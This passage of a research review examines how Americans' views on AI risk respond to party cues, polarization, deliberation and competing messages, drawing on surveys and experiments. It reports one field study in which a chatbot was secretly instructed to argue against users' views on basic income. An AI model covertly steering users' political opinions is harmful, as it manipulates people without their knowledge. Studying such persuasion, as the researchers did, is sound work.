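Sacks's statement is the closest to a race framing, and more people agreed with it than the 21% who disagreed. The Institute for Family Studies calls Andreessen's statement polarizing because 31% disagreed with it, nearly as many as agreed. The institute gives only the totals for all voters, which doesn't show whether that split follows party lines. It's also much easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that the government should remove red tape, so the ranking doesn't show that voters generally prefer caution to speed.

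Hiding the names kept people from judging the speaker instead of the statement. But who said something might also divide people in real life. A Democrat may like the sentence about red tape less after learning it came from Trump's adviser.

### Does it matter which party people hear about?

In political science, a party cue is information about where a party or leader stands. No published experiment appears to have measured people's support for a particular AI policy after telling them that Trump or leading Democrats support it. The closest experiment attributed a misuse of AI to a party.

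For their preregistered study *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) recruited about 1,480 participants each from Democrats, Republicans and independents through Prolific in June 2024. Some read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make fake videos of their opponents, others read the same text about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked participants, among other things, whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately.

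In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats said yes. Democrats who read about the fake videos were significantly more likely to want a halt, whichever party the text blamed. About 97% of them could say afterwards which party the text had blamed, so they hadn't overlooked the label.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the texts changed each party's support for a halt. Across all three groups, 34.5% of Democrats and 40.7% of Republicans wanted a halt. If the groups were equal in size, about 38% of the Democrats and 42% of the Republicans who read one of the two texts wanted one. On that assumption, support rose by about 10 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans, and the gap between the parties shrank from 11 points to about 4.

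This message may have brought the parties closer together, because it had more effect on the party that was less inclined to stop AI. But the two effects differ by about 7 points, with a margin of error about as large, and nearly 3,000 partisans were barely enough to test that difference. The text also described deception in elections, not extinction or a race, and blaming a party for misusing AI is different from saying that it wants AI regulated.

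A party label can weaken persuasion when it makes the source seem hostile. In a preregistered experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The conversation was 28% less persuasive for participants who first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party than for those who read a neutral message. An extinction warning might likewise have less effect on Republicans if they think it comes from their opponents. But bin Oslan found no such effect when a warning about China came from a think tank leaning toward the other party.

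How much people know about a policy may matter too. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested whether information and effort change the influence of party cues. People who received clear information about a policy relied less on the cues, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Most people know little about proposals such as licensing AI models, so a leader's endorsement could strongly influence their opinions. However, cues in real news articles tend to have smaller effects than the simplified cues in many experiments.

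*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered trial that has no results yet. Participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. They then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social problems, and rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. In September 2026, the registry listed the trial as "in development", with data collection due to end on November 1.

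The trial won't fill the gap because it varies which identity people have in mind, not what a party says about AI. It is also small, with 600 to 800 participants. Wang expects to detect a difference between two identity groups' responses only if it is at least 0.49 to 0.56 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect of a fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. For simple comparisons between groups, the minimum is 0.24 to 0.28.

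### Are the parties drifting apart anyway?

According to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 2023, concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 5 among Democrats. If both trends continue, the parties will diverge again, with Democrats more concerned than Republicans.

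Daily survey data suggest that Republicans overtook Democrats in their support for AI development. For *Support for AI Development* (2024, updated June 2026), Jones has surveyed 11 Americans a day through Prolific since April 2024, reaching 8,551 by the end of May 2026. Participants say how much they support further development of AI on a scale from −3 to 3. Average support fell from 0.99 to 0.46, but it fell at different rates in the two parties, and Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024.

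That was the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. If so, Democrats should become more supportive of AI when they regain power, whatever messages they hear about extinction or China. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things changed in those months, including the technology.

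Opinion of AI companies has also split by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. This doesn't seem to be a general trend across companies, since the average party gap for the ten best-rated companies fell slightly, from 2.55 to 2.3, in The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

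Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can evidently quarrel in public with one party's leaders without ending up with a large party gap.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) says that demand for AI regulation "is not a partisan issue", because majorities of both parties think the government has done too little. But the center's August 2026 topline report shows a gap of more than 20 points between those majorities.

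| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | about 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Opinion of AI grew more positive in the past year | 2026 | 35% | 44% | Axios |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | Annenberg |
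| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | Annenberg |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Feb.–March 2026 | 57% | 39% | Annenberg |
| | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | Annenberg |

Some of these questions are partly about President Trump. A Democrat who wants strict rules may not trust his administration to write them, so the 18-point gap in trust is weak evidence of who wants regulation. Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted their own country. Asking whether the government has done "too little" also invites people to judge the administration.

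The gap between the parties tends to be smaller when a question is about the technology or a specific rule. In a 2025 poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI will threaten the future of humanity, and the parties held nearly the same views on strict regulation. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed formal review of the most advanced models, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* This explanation would explain much of the apparent conflict, but it needs testing because the surveys differ in other ways.

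Public opinion can also change a lot without polarizing by party. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months.

Some party gaps have causes other than politics. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats use AI in 16% more of their work activities than Republicans do, but the gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation. Occupation may also partly explain party differences in worry about jobs, since Democrats are more likely to work in occupations that AI could affect.

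### How does a new issue become partisan?

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four debates over AI laws. They identify four things that can trigger partisan conflict over AI: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

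In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ on how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supporting formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, about 43 of them Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few participants, the margin of error for a party difference is about 18 points, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate disagreement about urgency.

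Political support can change quickly in legislative debates. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software works. Legislators dropped the bias requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

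In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans supported a bill limiting facial recognition in schools and policing, although its limits were stricter than the insurance rules. Six academics had spoken or written in favor of the bill, which combined policing with education. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of maneuver "subsystem shopping", in which advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

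Four cases can't prove that changing the argument won the votes, and the researchers studied only bills that became law, none of which concerned extinction or China. Still, the cases suggest that a warning about extinction may divide the parties less than a warning about biased software, because it doesn't revive an old argument about race. Advocates could lose that advantage once they propose a remedy such as a new federal agency.

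*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, fits this pattern. It reports that Republican officials were less supportive of government regulation of AI, and that the launch of ChatGPT didn't measurably change what officials of either party expected from the technology. The parties disagreed over government's role before most people had heard either side's warnings.

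An experiment could test whether the remedy or the warning divides people. Researchers would give some participants an extinction-risk appeal alone, and others the same appeal with a call for a federal agency, a call for companies to publish safety tests, or either call attributed to a party leader. They should also ask for participants' views beforehand, which could reduce the number of people needed. The reduction would be about 40% if earlier answers predicted later ones as well as they did in Annenberg's panel, where people's answers about AI's impact four months apart had a correlation of 0.64. Even then, researchers would need more than 7,000 people to detect a 5-point party difference when comparing just two of these messages.

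## What happens when people hear both sides and have time to think?

A message can win support without making people weigh the case for it. A frightened reader may accept whatever remedy comes with a warning, and a loyal one may back whatever seems to help her party or country, without considering the drawbacks. This loss of careful thought is separate from any loss of concern for present harms. Most experiments on AI messages can't detect it, because they record what people conclude a few minutes after reading one side and rarely record how they reached that conclusion.

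### What would show that people had stopped weighing the case?

If alarm kept people from thinking, those who saw an urgent message might look up less information than a control group, or only information that supported the message. Roniger asked whether people intended to find out more, but none of the AI experiments appears to have tracked what participants read afterward.

Alarmed people might also get worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Grace and Young came close to testing this by including a dummy argument about music production, but they didn't compare alarmed readers with calm ones, so the dummy argument's high rating may only show how carelessly people judge arguments in online surveys. Rethink Priorities collected people's reasons for rejecting the extinction statement, but everyone in that survey had read the statement, so there was no calmer group to compare them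 with.

Whether people will accept a stated downside is easier to measure. Both of Zhang and Dafoe's statements included one, and the nationalist text did not make people more willing to accept a worse arms race. This is mildly reassuring, although some people probably agree with an "even if" statement without taking in the second half.

A survey can also show people the objections before they decide. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this with 1,202 adults from online panels. Participants considered a rule requiring new AI programs to pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They read five arguments for the rule and five against it, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each was. Afterward, 79% favored the rule and 20% opposed it.

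Between 77% and 84% of participants found each supporting argument at least somewhat convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing one. The most convincing objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Since 69% found it at least somewhat convincing and 79% favored the rule, at least 48% of participants (69 + 79 − 100) must have done both. They may have weighed the trade-off and still supported the rule, or they may have politely called most arguments convincing. The top rating separates the two sides better, since 33% to 47% called each supporting argument "very convincing" and only 19% to 25% said so of each opposing one.

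After reading the arguments on both sides, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored testing, so the objection about federal officials did not divide the parties. But the Program for Public Consultation had no control group that decided without reading the arguments, so the result can't establish whether the arguments changed people's views.

The same survey included a version of the race argument. Participants considered a treaty to ban weapons that choose to fire without a human decision. One argument against the treaty was that countries and terrorists who refused to sign, or who cheated, would gain an advantage, and that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent found this combined argument convincing, so the result doesn't measure support for the race argument alone. The main argument for the treaty was that such weapons are too risky, and 81% found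 it convincing.

### Does anxiety make people think more or less?

Some political psychologists think anxiety can prompt people to think. According to affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed, people rely on habits such as party loyalty when they feel calm about politics. When something unfamiliar makes them anxious, they pay attention and look for information. If the theory is right, a frightening message about AI could make voters rely less on what their party says.

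People who search for more information don't necessarily search in a balanced way. In an experiment published in 2014, Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some participants anxious about immigration and then let them browse a mock news website with both threatening and unthreatening stories. Anxious participants were drawn to the threatening stories, remembered them better and agreed with them more.

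If AI works the same way, a reader alarmed by an extinction-risk appeal might spend an evening reading about AI and end up more alarmed, because she mostly chose articles that confirmed the danger. Researchers who counted only how many articles she read would consider her engaged and miss how one-sided her choices were. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI, and immigration is a poor stand-in in one respect, because most people already have firm views about it.

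### Who changed their minds at Harvard?

At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard some objections before giving a final answer. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI did.

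Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys, while the average rose by about 6 points. The median rose more because people chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint. The middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so the median jumped by 20 points even though 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times.

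People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers would change their views most if they were listening carefully, because they had the most to learn, but also if they couldn't spot the weak points in a confident speaker's case. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. That is possible, but the experts' decline comes from two people. The organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose views had just changed a great deal may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

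The two sides did not have equal time or equal advocates. Soares opened with an uninterrupted talk, while Kestin's job was to draw out Soares's arguments as well as challenge them. An opponent who believed the risk was small might have persuaded more people to lower their estimates. The organizers could have learned more by also surveying the audience between the talk and the conversation. If estimates had risen after the talk and fallen after the conversation, the objections would probably have been part of the reason for the fall.

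The Harvard event had no control group and its audience had chosen to come, so it couldn't show what deliberation does in general. The audience was unusually worried from the start. Its first average was about three times the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from that survey, but their version also told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A skeptical audience might have moved the other way after the same hour.

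### Where do views go after a weekend of deliberation?

Deliberative polls deal with some of these problems. Organizers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree. Participants answer the same survey before and after. In the better versions, a control group that doesn't take part in the discussions also answers the survey both times.

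The largest one on AI took place on October 28 and 29, 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compare them with 1,108 people who only answered the surveys. In all four countries, more participants thought AI had a positive impact after the weekend than before it:

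| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Proposals (of 36) on which participants' views changed significantly differently from the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 11 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4 |

The rise in positive views comes from comparing participants' views before and after deliberation. The comparison with the control group covers the proposals, and it provides good evidence overall that deliberation changed minds, but weak evidence for the United States. Across 36 proposals in each of four countries, the researchers found 30 significant differences, when chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States they found four, when chance would produce about two.

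People became more supportive of some things AI companies might do and less supportive of others. The largest change in the United States was a drop in support for chatbots using someone's past conversations without telling them. Support fell by 0.6 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 10, and in Brazil by more than 1.1. In Spain, the largest change was a rise of about 1 point in support for using past conversations when the person knows and can delete them. Participants in Spain and the United States came away with a better opinion of the technology, even though they also became over 11 percentage points more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data.

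Meta chose the countries and organized the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. A company that sells AI products may well prefer a forum on how chatbots should behave to one on whether anyone should build more powerful systems. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which makes crude bias less likely but doesn't change the forum's topic.

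The control group is also an imperfect comparison. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, a third of whom were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of these and assigned 1,502 to the control group. Only 39% of those invited came and finished, compared with 74% of the control group, so the participants were selected more heavily for keenness. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups started with mostly similar opinions in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals in Germany.

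A Norwegian deliberative poll with a control group had a similar result. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people to consider whether authorities should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, how to get people on welfare into work, and whether to grant parole. Participants were generally more supportive of these uses after learning about them. This is striking because parole is one of critics' most common examples of biased software.

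The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and drew the members from 177 volunteers, adjusting the draw to get a mix of ages, education and political views. In a survey at the end, 39 members reported, on average, a more favorable view of AI than before.

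Although they had a good opinion of AI, they called on politicians to regulate it "without delay". They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent audit body, and limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

The assembly gave loss of control less attention than the preliminary survey might suggest. In that survey of 734 people, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for jobs and 50% for biased decisions. Members chose five issues for their proposals, including work, education and the labeling of human creations, but none was specifically about losing control. They may have found it less pressing after discussing it, or harder to write a proposal about. The assembly was too small to settle the question and had no control group, and it relied heavily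 on speakers from the center that organized it.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 Americans, compared with a control group of 273, discussed software that makes decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Companies including Meta and Microsoft took part in that project. These events suggest that balanced discussion tends to make people warmer toward AI and more specific about the rules they want. They offer little support for the idea that an informed public becomes alarmed. They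 also give no reason to think that discussion would reduce alarm about extinction, because they were not mainly about extinction or a race with China.

The Harvard audience and participants in the deliberative polls moved in different directions, but the groups differed in too many ways to know why. The Harvard audience chose to attend, discussed extinction and heard from one committed advocate, while the poll participants came from broader samples, discussed everyday uses of AI and heard from several experts. A deliberative poll on whether to limit the most powerful AI, with equal time for advocates of extinction warnings and advocates of winning the race, would be far more informative than another forum on chatbots.

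### Do opposing messages cancel out, and how long do they last?

Few people can spend a weekend deliberating. Most hear an extinction warning one week and a politician talking about China the next. Political scientists call hearing opposing messages like these competitive framing, and Dennis Chong and James Druckman did much of the early work on it.

In experiments published in 2007, people read different combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth and about letting a hate group hold a rally. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the arguments tended to offset each other, and opinions ended up near those of people who had read neither. When a strong argument met a weak one, opinions moved toward the strong one, even if people had read the weak one more often. So competition can reduce the effect of framing, but the side with the stronger argument still gains. "Strong"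 here means that people in an earlier test found the argument compelling, not that it was true.

The result depends on when people encounter each side. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who had formed a considered opinion when they read the first message were more likely to keep that opinion.

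If the same holds for AI, reading an extinction-risk appeal and a race framing side by side might not change people's opinions, while reading them a month apart would favor whichever came second. No published AI experiment appears to have tested this. Grace and Young came closest to testing competing messages when they listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Opposing messages may not always cancel out. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign petitions by about as much as the purely optimistic one.

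That experiment also appears to be the only one on AI framings with a follow-up survey, and by then the effect of its warning about jobs was no longer detectable. If the four follow-up groups were equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between two of them was about 5 points, so most of the original 6.7-point rise had probably gone, but a few points could have remained. Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and Palm and colleagues all measured opinion in the same survey that presented the message, so the effects they found might have faded by the following week.

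Longer follow-ups are possible. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin uses a large deliberation experiment with a follow-up a year later, during the midterm elections, to examine whether taking part had influenced how people voted.

### How far can a single test overstate everyday influence?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used a field experiment to compare persuasion in a focused test with persuasion in ordinary life, in the same group of people. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot the team had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against the person's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.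 The rest used a normal chatbot. At the end, some of those people also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). Across the full set of questions, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument.

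Part of the reason is that people rarely saw the message. The researchers chose basic income because it touches on work and money, so they expected it to come up often. When it didn't, they added an economics news story and suggested topics. Still, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it. In a survey experiment, by contrast, researchers show everyone the message and pay them to read it.

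Missed messages explain only some of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people who received a covert argument because of their assignment, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations. That is about twice the overall figure of 0.034 but less than a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words naming a basic income in each conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many people had also read them weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the overall effect was nearly three times as large as in the full sample, though this comparison wasn't randomized.

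Velez and colleagues ran a side test that gives a rough idea of how fast an effect fades. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. Both figures have margins of error above 0.07, so the speed of the decline is quite uncertain.

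Most AI framing experiments resemble the open conversation, in that people get a concentrated message on one subject and answer questions about it almost at once. These experiments probably overstate the effect of an article or speech on the public, many of whom will never see it. But dividing every treatment effect by ten would be wrong, because the covert and open messages differed in length and force as well as setting, and a campaign doesn't have to hide its purpose. A front-page extinction warning, for example, is more like a brief open appeal than a hint in a chat about household budgets.

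The choice of sample may add to the overstatement. Before the field experiment, the team tested open conversations about a basic income on Prolific, the panel that supplied participants for many of the AI studies. The two AI models moved opinion there by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among voters in the field experiment. The tests differed in other ways, so the panel may not be the cause, but the gap is a reason to expect smaller effects when someone repeats a Prolific result with people who don't regularly take paid surveys.
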